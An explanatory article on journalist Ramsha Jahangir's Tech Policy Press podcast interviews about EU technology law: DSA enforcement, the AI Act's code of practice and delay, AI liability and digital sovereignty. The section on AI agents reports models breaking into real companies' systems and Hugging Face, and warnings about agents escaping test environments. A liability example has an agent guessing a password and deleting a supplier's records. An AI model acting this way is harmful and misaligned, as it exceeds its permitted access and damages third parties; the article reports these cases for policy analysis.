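# Ramsha Jahangir's Tech Policy Press podcast interviews on AI policy

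## Who Ramsha Jahangir is and what the interviews cover

Ramsha Jahangir is a Pakistani journalist and the deputy editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. She is one of several hosts of its podcast and presented at least twelve episodes between March 2025 and October 2026, interviewing politicians, a regulator, researchers and reporters. Most of the interviews are about how the European Union writes and enforces its technology laws. They took place while the EU was phasing in its law on artificial intelligence and already reconsidering parts of it.

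That law, the AI Act, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses of AI outright, puts heavy requirements on others, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most uses alone. Its rules apply in stages. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms such as X, Instagram and TikTok, especially how they moderate content and handle risks to users. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms itself. Some of Jahangir's work also concerns the Global Majority, a name for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions, who together make up most of the world's population.

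### Career

Jahangir's earlier reporting was about Pakistan. According to Tech Policy Press' *Fellowships 2024*, she wrote for Dawn, the country's leading English-language newspaper, and published investigations in Coda Story and elsewhere. Her Dawn author page, *Ramsha Jahangir*, shows the kind of stories she covered. In April 2022, just after Imran Khan lost office as prime minister, she reported on his supporters' online campaign. Nearly half a million users took part when Khan spoke through Twitter's live audio feature, and a hashtag rejecting the "imported" government that had replaced his drew 17 million tweets. In August 2024, she wrote about the authorities' admission that they had updated a "web management system", officially for cyber security.

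She also led policy and communications at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body in which technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors work on free expression and privacy. According to her staff biography, Tech Policy Press' *Ramsha Jahangir*, she still occasionally represents GNI as a senior fellow. The tie is relevant because GNI's corporate members have included Google and Meta, whose platforms fall under the DSA.

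Jahangir was a guest on the podcast before she hosted it. In 2024 she held one of seven Tech Policy Press reporting fellowships. That February, Justin Hendrix, the publication's chief executive and editor, interviewed her about Pakistan's election and its chaotic aftermath in *Pakistan and the Intersection of Tech & Elections* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2024). The following January, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) announced her as a full-time associate editor. She was senior editor by February 2026 and deputy editor by October 2026.

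She has a master's degree in journalism, media and globalization from the University of Amsterdam and splits her time between Amsterdam and Karachi. Her Amsterdam base probably explains some of her choice of guests, since two of her episodes feature members of the DSA Observatory, a research group with close ties to the university. Her interests are wider than her guest list suggests. As a guest on *Ep.05 Changing Landscapes*, a podcast episode from the Centre for Communication Governance at an Indian university, she discussed how geopolitics drives technology policy in Europe, under the Trump administration and in Global Majority countries.

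### The podcast and its hosts

Tech Policy Press publishes reporting, analysis and opinion. It has more than 2,000 contributors, according to CPDP's *Ramsha Jahangir*, a speaker page from a Brussels conference on data protection. Its podcast comes out weekly, sometimes more often, and had reached 309 episodes by May 2026, roughly 210 hours of audio, according to one directory. Most episodes run between 33 and 47 minutes. They are usually interviews with one to four guests who have just published something or who follow a current dispute closely. The website has lightly edited transcripts of many episodes.

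Hendrix hosts the most episodes. Cristiano Lima-Strong, another editor, usually covers American legislation and antitrust cases. Anika Collier Navaroli made a series called *Through to Thriving* while she was a fellow in 2025, and contributing editor Dean Jackson and several other fellows have also hosted episodes. Jahangir's share is small. She certainly hosted eight of the 100 episodes that Tech Policy Press released between 6 March 2025 and 10 May 2026.

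Jahangir's episodes are only part of the podcast's coverage of European policy. Hendrix covered the Commission's first fine under the DSA in December 2025. *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the anti-regulatory mood on the continent, and *Taking Stock of the UK Tech Policy 'Muddle'* (Hendrix, 2026) covers Britain under a new prime minister.

### The episodes

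| Date | Guests and their roles | Subject | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2025 | Rina Chandran (Rest of World), Natalia Antelava (Coda Story), Anupriya Datta (Euractiv), Anisha Dutta (investigative reporter) | Covering technology and power from outside the US | Several |
| 8 April 2025 | Jacob van de Kerkhof (Utrecht University), Matteo Fabbri (IMT School, Lucca), doctoral researchers | Secrecy in DSA enforcement | EU |
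| 13 May 2025 | Pratik Sinha (co-founder, Alt News), Asad Baig (founder, Media Matters for Democracy) | Fact-checking during the India-Pakistan conflict | South Asia |
| 15 June 2025 | Kai Zenner (head of office to Axel Voss, Member of the European Parliament) | The AI Act's rollout; digital sovereignty | EU |
| 13 July 2025 | Luca Bertuzzi (senior AI correspondent, MLex) | The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | EU |
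| 8 October 2025 | Thomas Hughes (chief executive, Appeals Centre Europe), Paddy Leerssen (University of Amsterdam, DSA Observatory) | Settling DSA disputes out of court | EU |
| 23 November 2025 | Leevi Saari (AI Now Institute), Julia Smakman (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Proposals to amend EU digital laws; sovereignty | EU |
| 15 February 2026 | John Albert, Paddy Leerssen, Magdalena Jozwiak (DSA Observatory) | The DSA after two years in full effect | EU |
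| 31 May 2026 | Wojciech Wiewiórowski (European Data Protection Supervisor), Paul De Hert (founder of the CPDP conference) | Data protection and debates in Brussels; presented with Hendrix | EU |
| 31 May 2026 | Nico Schmidt (Investigate Europe), Christiaan van Veen (Leitmotiv, a think tank) | Secrecy about data centers' energy and water use | EU |
| 12 July 2026 | Maximilian Negele (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Frederike Kaltheuner (adviser, AI Now Institute) | Europe's dependence on foreign AI | EU |
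| 18 October 2026 | Risto Uuk (Future of Life Institute), Brando Benifei (Member of the European Parliament) | Who should pay when AI causes harm | EU |

Ten of the twelve episodes concern the European Union, one concerns South Asia and one covers several regions. None is mainly about Africa or Latin America. The South Asian and multi-region episodes both date from Jahangir's first months as a host. All the episodes from June 2025, when Jahangir (2025) interviewed Zenner in *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More*, through October 2026 concern the EU. Together the twelve last a little under seven hours. The shortest is the 21-minute briefing with Bertuzzi, and the longest is the 47-minute argument between Negele and Kaltheuner.

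The count of twelve episodes is a minimum. The published description of a January 2026 episode about *Governing Digital China*, a book by Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, doesn't name the host. For much of the summer of 2026, podcast directories list only the titles of Tech Policy Press episodes. The first weeks of 2025, mid-August to early October 2026, and November 2026 onward could each add an episode or two.

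The table lists 24 people, one of whom, Leerssen, appeared twice. (The conference episode has two long interviews and shorter contributions from other people.) Eight are journalists or fact-checkers, and seven are academic researchers. Five work for or advise think tanks and advocacy groups. Three hold public office or work for someone who does, and the last, Hughes, runs a body that settles disputes between platforms and users.

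Nobody on that list works for a large technology company or speaks for the European Commission, which supervises the biggest platforms and proposed the laws under discussion. Listeners mostly hear the views of the Commission and the companies secondhand. Some guests also have working ties to Tech Policy Press. Jahangir (2026), in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, questions Schmidt about an investigation that the site had co-published, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, hosts Kaltheuner, who had co-written a series for the site. The guests may still be right, but agreement among them is weak evidence of agreement in Brussels.

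### Three episodes on the Digital Services Act

The DSA episodes have little to do with AI, but they discuss how hard it is for outsiders to see whether a law is working, a problem the EU's AI law will share. Van de Kerkhof and Fabbri appeared in April 2025, days after *The New York Times* reported on the Commission's long investigation of X, formerly Twitter. According to Tech Policy Press, the public record of most DSA cases consists of press releases, and the Commission does not spell out its enforcement strategy or methods. Fabbri had just published an article on one of the few visible tools, the formal requests for information that the Commission sends to platforms, using X as a case study.

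In October 2025, Hughes and Leerssen discussed figures on disputes brought under Article 21 of the DSA, which lets users take a complaint about a moderation decision to an independent, certified body instead of a court. Users can complain about a deleted post, a suspended account, lost advertising income, or a platform's decision to leave up content they had flagged. These bodies cannot force a platform to comply, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. By the time of the interview, Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs, had ruled on about 1,500 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them.

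The 75 percent total combines decisions that the Centre found incorrect with cases that platforms lost by default because they never supplied the content for review, so it isn't an error rate. The users who appeal also presumably have stronger grievances than most, and 1,500 cases is a tiny fraction of what platforms decide in a day. The defaults suggest that some platforms were not taking part in the process properly. The Centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, the content moderation "supreme court" that Meta created and paid for, so money from one of the largest platforms helped set up a body that reviews platforms. Leerssen, whose group monitors how the DSA works in practice, was there to give an outside view.

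In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first formal finding that a company had broken the DSA. By the next day Elon Musk, who owns X, was calling for the EU to be abolished. Jahangir's third DSA episode came two months later, before the DSA Observatory's conference in Amsterdam. She asked three of the Observatory's researchers what the first years of enforcement had clarified, what remained opaque, and what it meant to study the law in that political climate.

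The DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. One covers information that is already public. The other, Article 40(4), covers internal material, such as how a recommendation system works. *Taking the Temperature of Tech Policy Debates in Brussels at CPDP* (Jahangir, Hendrix and Faler, 2026) is a May 2026 episode recorded around the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference. In it, Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said that, according to the Commission, researchers had made 49 submissions under Article 40(4) and none had yet been approved. Mark Scott, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, guessed that the first peer-reviewed study using such data would appear in 2030 at the earliest.

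Jahangir had moderated a panel there on the Trump administration's targeting of researchers. In her account of it, she distinguished pressure meant to stop a particular piece of work from pressure meant as a signal to the whole field, and put the attacks on researchers, from within Europe as well as from the US, in the second group. The Commission was reportedly considering a complaint against technology companies for disclosing personal details of 30 of its staff, who were named in a report shared with the US government. The panel left open whether researchers named in such reports had the same protection, and who could file a complaint for them.

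### Data protection, and Jahangir's own voice

The CPDP episode is also unusual because Jahangir, who normally asks the questions, talks with Hendrix as a colleague and gives some of her own opinions. One is about the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposals to amend several digital laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. She thought the participants had no shared definition of the problem the proposals were supposed to solve. Some panels debated single articles, while others debated whether EU lawmaking as a whole had failed.

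Jahangir interviewed Wiewiórowski, who advises on new legislation and heads the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. He thought the GDPR needed adjusting without changing its principles. He liked the proposals on scientific research and could accept part of those on cookie banners, but he worried about a new definition of personal data, which determines what the law covers. The Commission had proposed writing part of a Court of Justice judgment into the law only six months after the ruling, and he feared this would undermine the court's earlier case law on the GDPR's scope. He said "It might be true" when asked whether civil society groups were right that the plan would gut privacy protection.

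De Hert's position was less clear. He passed on the complaint that the omnibus lacked evidence, but said Commission officials on a panel that day had answered a related complaint, about the missing impact assessment, rather well. He didn't say they had convinced him. His own criticism was that the argument should have happened in public much sooner. He partly blamed European companies, saying they negotiate through "secret back doors" and avoid conferences where somebody might disagree with them.

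## Interviews on the EU's AI Act, its delay and AI liability

Jahangir recorded an interview during each of three debates about AI policy. In June 2025, people in Brussels were arguing about whether the AI Act would start on time. A month later, the debate was about whether AI companies would sign a voluntary code, and by October 2026 it was about who should pay for damage caused by an AI system.

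### Zenner on a short delay

Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the conservative European People's Party. He told Jahangir that probably not even the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, knew whether the AI Act would take effect on schedule. Industry, the US government and other foreign partners were pressing the Commission to delay the law or soften the guidelines it was still writing.

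Zenner's party and the liberals had called the timetable too ambitious when Parliament first negotiated the Act. Governments had to set up supervisory authorities, companies needed risk management systems, and standards bodies had to write technical standards. Others had dismissed the objection, he said, and now it looked as if nobody would be ready. He and Voss could support a "very, very small and targeted delay" while the authorities got organized. They opposed a long pause or any major change to the Act's content, because a strong majority had voted for it as it was.

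Zenner also said people in Parliament were hearing of a split inside the Commission, with some officials wanting to make enforcement of the Act part of the tariff talks with the Trump administration and others wanting to keep European law out of them. He named no one.

Jahangir asked Zenner whether he recognized the message that even a targeted pause would send while so many other countries were watching. He agreed that this was a real danger, because a badly explained delay could open "the box of Pandora" and suggest that the EU no longer believed in its own digital laws. He wanted the Commission to say exactly what it was delaying and why, and to stop blaming only national governments and companies. It could admit, for example, that the AI Office needed another six months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and publish a plan for those months. He said "real leadership"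 on this was missing.

She had also asked about enforcement capacity. Zenner praised the Commission's enforcement staff, who he said often worked day and night, but thought that hiring more of them wouldn't be enough, because separate units were handling laws that overlap. A single deepfake, for example, can fall under the GDPR, the AI Act and the DSA. He and several co-authors had proposed moving enforcement to a more independent digital agency, like BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators. If that lacked political support, he said, the regulators could at least meet in a coordination forum, as British regulators do.

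A forum would help with the deepfake problem but not the tariff problem. The Commission would still be negotiating trade with Washington while deciding whether to fine American companies, and only the agency would separate those jobs.

Zenner also worried about the Commission's new enthusiasm for cutting rules. He said that cutting them without an overall plan would turn "incoherent overregulation" into "incoherent deregulation" and leave the same mess.

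### Bertuzzi on the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps makers of general-purpose models show they comply with the AI Act. Days later, in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, Jahangir (2025) interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI for the regulatory news service MLex.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories promise to document their models and to avoid using copyrighted material without permission. The safety chapter is for the most advanced models, whose large-scale dangers the Act calls systemic risks. Their makers need internal procedures for finding and reducing those risks, and protection against intruders and disloyal staff. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, they must also report a serious and irreversible disruption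 of critical infrastructure within two days, a cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death caused by a model within ten days.

Officially, companies that signed would get less paperwork and more legal clarity. Bertuzzi thought politics mattered at least as much. Brussels had once boasted that the rest of the world would copy the AI Act as the next GDPR, but within a year many people saw it as an obstacle to catching up in technology. The Commission needed signatures to show that the Act did not hold back innovation. It had suggested a grace period for signatories in private meetings, but admitted this only after press reports.

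Companies that refused would go on what Bertuzzi called the "bad guys list". The Commission could not enforce the rules on models until August 2026, but it could start asking questions earlier and have a case ready. Bertuzzi wasn't sure the Commission would carry out the threat, because it had enforced other digital laws cautiously.

Jahangir raised a complaint from members of Parliament that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing risk. Bertuzzi replied that nobody he spoke to was happy with the Code, and that the model makers seemed unhappiest. Jahangir then asked whether companies could sign only the parts they liked. Bertuzzi thought a voluntary code would logically allow it, but that if all the main companies opted out of copyright or risk reduction, that part of the Code would mean nothing. He expected the Commission to allow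 partial signing only as a last resort.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Anthropic, and separately lists Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. So one important company did choose among the chapters, but the mass opt-out that worried Bertuzzi didn't happen. Two big Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

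The Code was less voluntary than it looked. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A large company could still refuse, as Meta did. Signing also gave companies access to a task force, led by the AI Office, on how to put the Code into practice. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined it in early 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

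Under the AI Act, a company that follows official European technical standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators start by assuming it has obeyed the law. Following the Code does not give companies that presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

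### "Stop the clock"

The companies that wanted to "stop the clock" were mostly worried about another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Here too, following technical standards is the usual way to show compliance, and the standards were late. The Act allowed two years for writing them, but Bertuzzi told Jahangir that a good standard can take up to four, because the companies and civil society groups involved work for free and have to reach a consensus. Without standards, businesses would have to meet legal duties with no agreed way of doing so.

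The regulators weren't ready either. The Commission had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit and still had no lead scientist. Hardly any EU country was on track to meet the August 2025 deadline for appointing its national authorities. Zenner's party had an interest in being proved right about the timetable, but a reporter with no stake in it came to much the same view, which supports his case.

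Bertuzzi expected a pause of about a year for the high-risk rules but doubted that it would solve the problem. He thought negotiators need a deadline to agree on a standard when so much money depends on it, and that a postponement might leave everyone in the same position a year later.

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers then split off the AI part and hurried it through. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where national governments vote, did so on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

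| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
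| Ban on AI made to produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Bertuzzi's forecast was close, since the two delays to the high-risk rules are sixteen and twelve months. Zenner's side did less well, since the delay is at least twice the six months he had used as an illustration and lawmakers did reopen the text. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists a narrower definition of the "safety components" that count as high-risk, lighter rules for machinery and a softer duty to train staff in using AI. But the law firm also thinks the delay does not materially reduce the work businesses must do, so the changes were far from the wholesale rewriting Zenner feared.

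On enforcement, lawmakers did nearly the opposite of creating the independent agency Zenner proposed. They expanded the Commission's role by giving its AI Office more power, including supervision of some AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms.

Zenner also didn't get the frank explanation he wanted. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers attribute the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies to late standards and slow preparations "at national level", which is close to the finger-pointing he had complained about. The AI Office's shortages would have been a poor excuse anyway, because its enforcement date didn't change.

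Critics on both sides objected to the delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that it would hurt consumers. A biased model might deny someone a loan without the person ever knowing. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time.

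So far the standards bodies have made little use of that time. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first official standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The others are still in preparation, about a year before the first high-risk rules apply. Bertuzzi's doubt about postponing deadlines looks well founded.

### Uuk and Benifei on AI agents

By the third interview, the Commission had its enforcement powers, and the news was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. During a cybersecurity test, a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts questioned how far the Commission's powers reach in such cases.

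In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) first spoke to Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said that the AI Office could now demand information from companies and potentially fine them. The Commission sent its first requests about three weeks after these powers began on 2 August, asking developers about their safety practices. MLex had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received them. Two of those three had signed the Code, so signing did not exempt them from requests. It is still unknown whether signing will reduce any fines they face.

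Uuk also said that EU leaders now talked openly about losing control of AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, had discussed it on Finnish television. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had warned Parliament about agents that escape their test environments or insert malicious code, and about future systems that might improve themselves. Virkkunen held that the AI Act already covers the risks from autonomous agents, and she repeated this at a summit in Dublin that week.

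Several members of Parliament disagreed. Uuk said they saw a gap in the law because neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when a big AI company's experiments went wrong. They included Voss, Zenner's boss, who had also criticized the Commission for not enforcing the AI Act strictly enough.

Jahangir's second guest was Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and one of the AI Act's lead negotiators. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he argued the Act was never a general system of compensation. A regulator can fine a company for breaking the rules, but the victim gets none of the money. To get compensation, a victim generally has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is especially difficult when an AI system makes its own decisions.

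The AI Liability Directive was supposed to make that easier. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in early 2025 that it would drop the proposal. Victims would still have had to rely on national laws based on fault. But according to Covington's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, courts could have presumed fault or causation in certain situations, leaving the company to disprove it, and victims would have had better access to the company's evidence. The study, written for Parliament, went further and proposed strict liability for high-risk AI, under which a victim has to show that the system caused harm but not that anyone was careless.

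Reviving the directive's old text might not satisfy everyone who regrets its loss. Uuk's organization, the Future of Life Institute, had criticized the directive for underestimating how hard it is to get understandable evidence about what happens inside an AI system, especially an advanced general-purpose one.

### Who would pay? An example

Suppose a large company makes a general-purpose model. A small software firm uses the model to build an agent that maintains computer systems, and an online shop runs the agent with wide permissions. While looking for a missing file, the agent guesses a password, gets into the server of one of the shop's suppliers and deletes the supplier's order records. The supplier can't trade for two days.

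The supplier has to work out whom to sue. The shop says it used the settings in the manual. The software firm says it instructed the agent to stay inside the shop's own systems and cannot find out why the model did not follow that instruction. The model maker says it never tested the model with those tools and permissions, because the software firm and the shop chose them. All three may be partly right. They hold the records that could settle the matter, and the supplier may struggle to get them.

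Even if the AI Office fined the model maker, the supplier would still bear its loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, so a company couldn't use it to recover two days' lost sales. The abandoned directive might have helped the supplier prove causation, but its rules on handing over evidence applied to high-risk systems, and a shop's maintenance agent probably isn't one. The strict liability proposal is also limited to high-risk systems.

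Another remedy is joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, who then divide the cost among themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* presents this as protection for small businesses, because large technology companies otherwise shift the risk downstream to firms like the one that built the agent. Zenner, writing in a personal capacity in *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, says AI developers are in most cases best placed to manage the overall risk. That seems right for a flaw in the model, but it's less clear in this example, where the shop decided how much the agent could access.

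If a company's model breaks into somebody else's network during a test before release, the victim can more easily tell whom to blame, since there may be no software firm or shop involved. The AI Act was written mainly for models and systems that companies put on the market, which is one reason scientific advisers have called for closer oversight of models that companies use only internally.

### The case against new rules

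Opponents of a new liability law spoke in Parliament on 22 October 2026, four days after the episode came out. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, opposed more regulation in general. Soares reported her as saying that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones, and that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she also argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

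Although it is reasonable to want to see how a law works before adding another, the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules, and they won't answer Benifei's point about compensation even when they are in force. The competitiveness argument is also open to dispute, since CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that dropping the directive would hurt European companies by denying them legal certainty. A firm that builds products on someone else's model may well prefer to know in advance what it would have to pay for. Síkela's point about the national governments is harder to answer, because no directive can pass without their agreement in the Council.

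The supporters don't all want the same law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, asked for the old directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would deal with incidents like the Gemini incident. Voss called for liability requirements as part of an international inspection system for AI, so Kokalari was not speaking for the whole EPP. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

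In the October debate, the Commission defended its withdrawal of the directive and offered no replacement. The revised Product Liability Directive, as adopted in 2024, gave governments until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In early December, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*.

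## Interviews on digital sovereignty and who controls infrastructure

In the second half of the June 2025 interview, Jahangir turned from the AI Act to digital sovereignty, broadly a state's or region's ability to control the technology it depends on. She said everybody had their own definition and asked Zenner for his. The subject mattered in Brussels mainly because of the United States. American companies dominate almost every major layer of the software Europe uses, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament.

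### What Zenner means by sovereignty

Zenner described digital sovereignty as the opposite of protectionism. He would start with critical dependencies, where Europe has to rely on a single foreign company that may not share its values. He thought Europe should then look for alternatives, without necessarily excluding that company. Some could come from trusted partners such as Canada or South Korea, and Europe should build its own only where they would have a chance in the market. He thought Europe was still among the leaders in biotechnology and quantum technology, but saw no point in paying for a European browser or social network that nobody would use.

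These aims can conflict. Cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage over the internet, is one of Europe's most serious dependencies, and its own cloud companies are small. If Europe builds only where it can compete, it will have to leave much of the cloud to foreign partners, but neither Canada nor South Korea has a provider on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft.

Zenner mentioned Gaia-X as a possible model. The project aims to link European and non-European cloud providers through technical protocols and a shared list of rules and values. Its record is discouraging. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* cites a 2024 AI Now Institute report, according to which Gaia-X's chief executive acknowledged there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means". European cloud providers' market share fell from 26 to 10 percent between 2017 and 2020, though Gaia-X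 can't have caused much of that decline because it only started toward the end of the period.

### Why the first push failed

Jahangir asked why the idea had come back now, and why the EU had struggled with it before. Zenner said the first real push he had seen came in 2019 and 2020, under Thierry Breton, then France's member of the Commission, but the pandemic and other crises took attention away from it. He also blamed the campaigners, himself included, for sounding protectionist. They seemed to want "an Airbus for every part of the tech stack", a reference to the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with Boeing. This made it easy for opponents to criticize them.

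He thought many of the Commission's plans were good but that national governments hadn't invested enough in them. Governments wanted projects in their own countries, companies were unwilling to form joint ventures, and nobody could agree whether to use equipment from China's Huawei.

His example was edge nodes, small computing sites close to users that reduce the delay in sending data. The EU wants 10,000 of them by 2030, and Zenner thought there had been three the year before the interview. The Commission had estimated nearly 1,200 for 2023 in its monitoring, so either he had the number wrong or the transcript is missing a word such as "thousand". His broader point still holds, since 1,200 is about an eighth of the target.

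By 2025, Zenner saw a better chance. Donald Trump was back in the White House, there were wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, had written influential reports on Europe's economic weaknesses. He also hoped that the movement had learned from its mistakes.

That movement now included EuroStack, a campaign for European alternatives at every layer of digital infrastructure, from chips to cloud services and software. Zenner called it "our EuroStack movement". But a year later, in the episode from the CPDP conference, Mark Scott told Jahangir and colleagues that the EuroStack camp wanted to "rip and replace" American technology, with support from European companies that had their own business reasons. Zenner had argued for something much milder, so EuroStack supporters can want quite different things.

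Scott heard three other conversations about sovereignty at the conference. One was about the Commission's geopolitical plans. In another, companies defended international connections and presented themselves as good European citizens. He had some sympathy with the companies, because nobody can replace American products quickly. The third conversation gave him the most hope. It was about working with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea to develop common standards and open source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse.

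Jahangir agreed with Scott and called digital sovereignty a "container term" that lets people pursue incompatible objectives without resolving them. Talk of "Made in Europe" bothered her most, because the technology doesn't work that way. A European cloud company, for example, may well run on American-designed chips from a factory in Taiwan.

### The CLOUD Act

American cloud companies have responded to the sovereignty debate by offering to keep European customers' data in Europe. Jahangir asked Zenner whether that was enough, given the CLOUD Act. Under this 2018 US law, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

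Suppose a hospital in Munich keeps its patient records with the German subsidiary of an American cloud company, on servers in Frankfurt. If the parent company can access the records, a US court can order it to produce them, even though the servers are in Germany. The company might then have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European privacy law.

Zenner replied that American offers vary widely. He said some companies only pretend to respect European standards, while others give customers almost complete control over how they store their data, or set up services that are really outside the American company's control. He had two or three companies in mind but wouldn't name them.

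He thought it was "very easy" to tell the good offers from the bad, which seems optimistic. A company's promise to protect its customers does not release it from a court order. It might help if the American company could not read the data, for instance because only the customer has the encryption keys, but a hospital's purchasing department would need a good deal of technical knowledge to check that.

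Zenner would use European suppliers for the most sensitive work. He criticized a deal between a German secret service and an American technology company, arguing that no foreign law should be able to put a country's most secret data at risk. He said European clouds lack the scale and range of American ones but are good enough for such specialized uses. He could accept American services for less sensitive work, but gave no rule for cases in between, such as hospital records or tax files.

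In the long run, he wanted an international agreement. Talks with the US had made some progress under President Biden but stopped while the new administration filled the key posts. He thought Europe was partly to blame, because the Commission's digital, justice and trade departments and the national governments were all telling Washington different things.

### The sovereignty compact, and who pays

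Zenner and his co-authors had spent almost a year on a paper about Europe's digital future. It proposed six principles for all the EU's digital laws and programs, including that products from different makers should work together and that customers should be able to switch suppliers. But EU governments have blocked some economic reforms for about 15 years, and Zenner did not expect all 27 governments to agree now.

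The paper proposed a "sovereignty compact", in which willing countries would go first and others could join later. Europe did this with the euro and with the Schengen area, where countries dropped border checks between them. Zenner's example was a technology sovereignty fund for fast-growing European companies, which would also try to attract larger venture capital investors. Only countries that helped create the fund would benefit. Digital education, where the EU has little legal power, could work the same way. Ten countries might start joint courses while the other 17 watched how they went.

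The idea would probably work better for funds and courses than for regulation. Companies already complain that national rules divide the European market, and new rules in ten countries would divide it further.

Jahangir then asked who would pay, when energy and living costs were rising and not every government could afford new infrastructure. Zenner suggested that countries with money could start, and pointed to Germany, which had borrowed heavily for an infrastructure fund. But he and his co-authors did not want the public sector to pay for everything. They preferred something like Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker's €315 billion investment plan of the previous decade, in which most of the money was private. Zenner said Europe had found money for COVID and Ukraine and could find it for this too.

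His answer only partly addresses her question. Private investors will pay for infrastructure that earns a return, but the secure services Zenner wants for spies and other sensitive users have few customers. He also hoped that companies would now think more about "the greater good", although he said earlier projects had failed partly because companies did not. If only richer countries can afford to join the fund at first, the early benefits will go to them.

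### Sovereignty and the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, European leaders promised more digital sovereignty at a summit in Berlin. The next day, in Brussels, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen some of the EU's digital laws. In *Simplification or sovereignty*, Bruno Liebhaberg (2025), who founded the Brussels think tank CERRE, saw a "striking contrast" between the events of that week.

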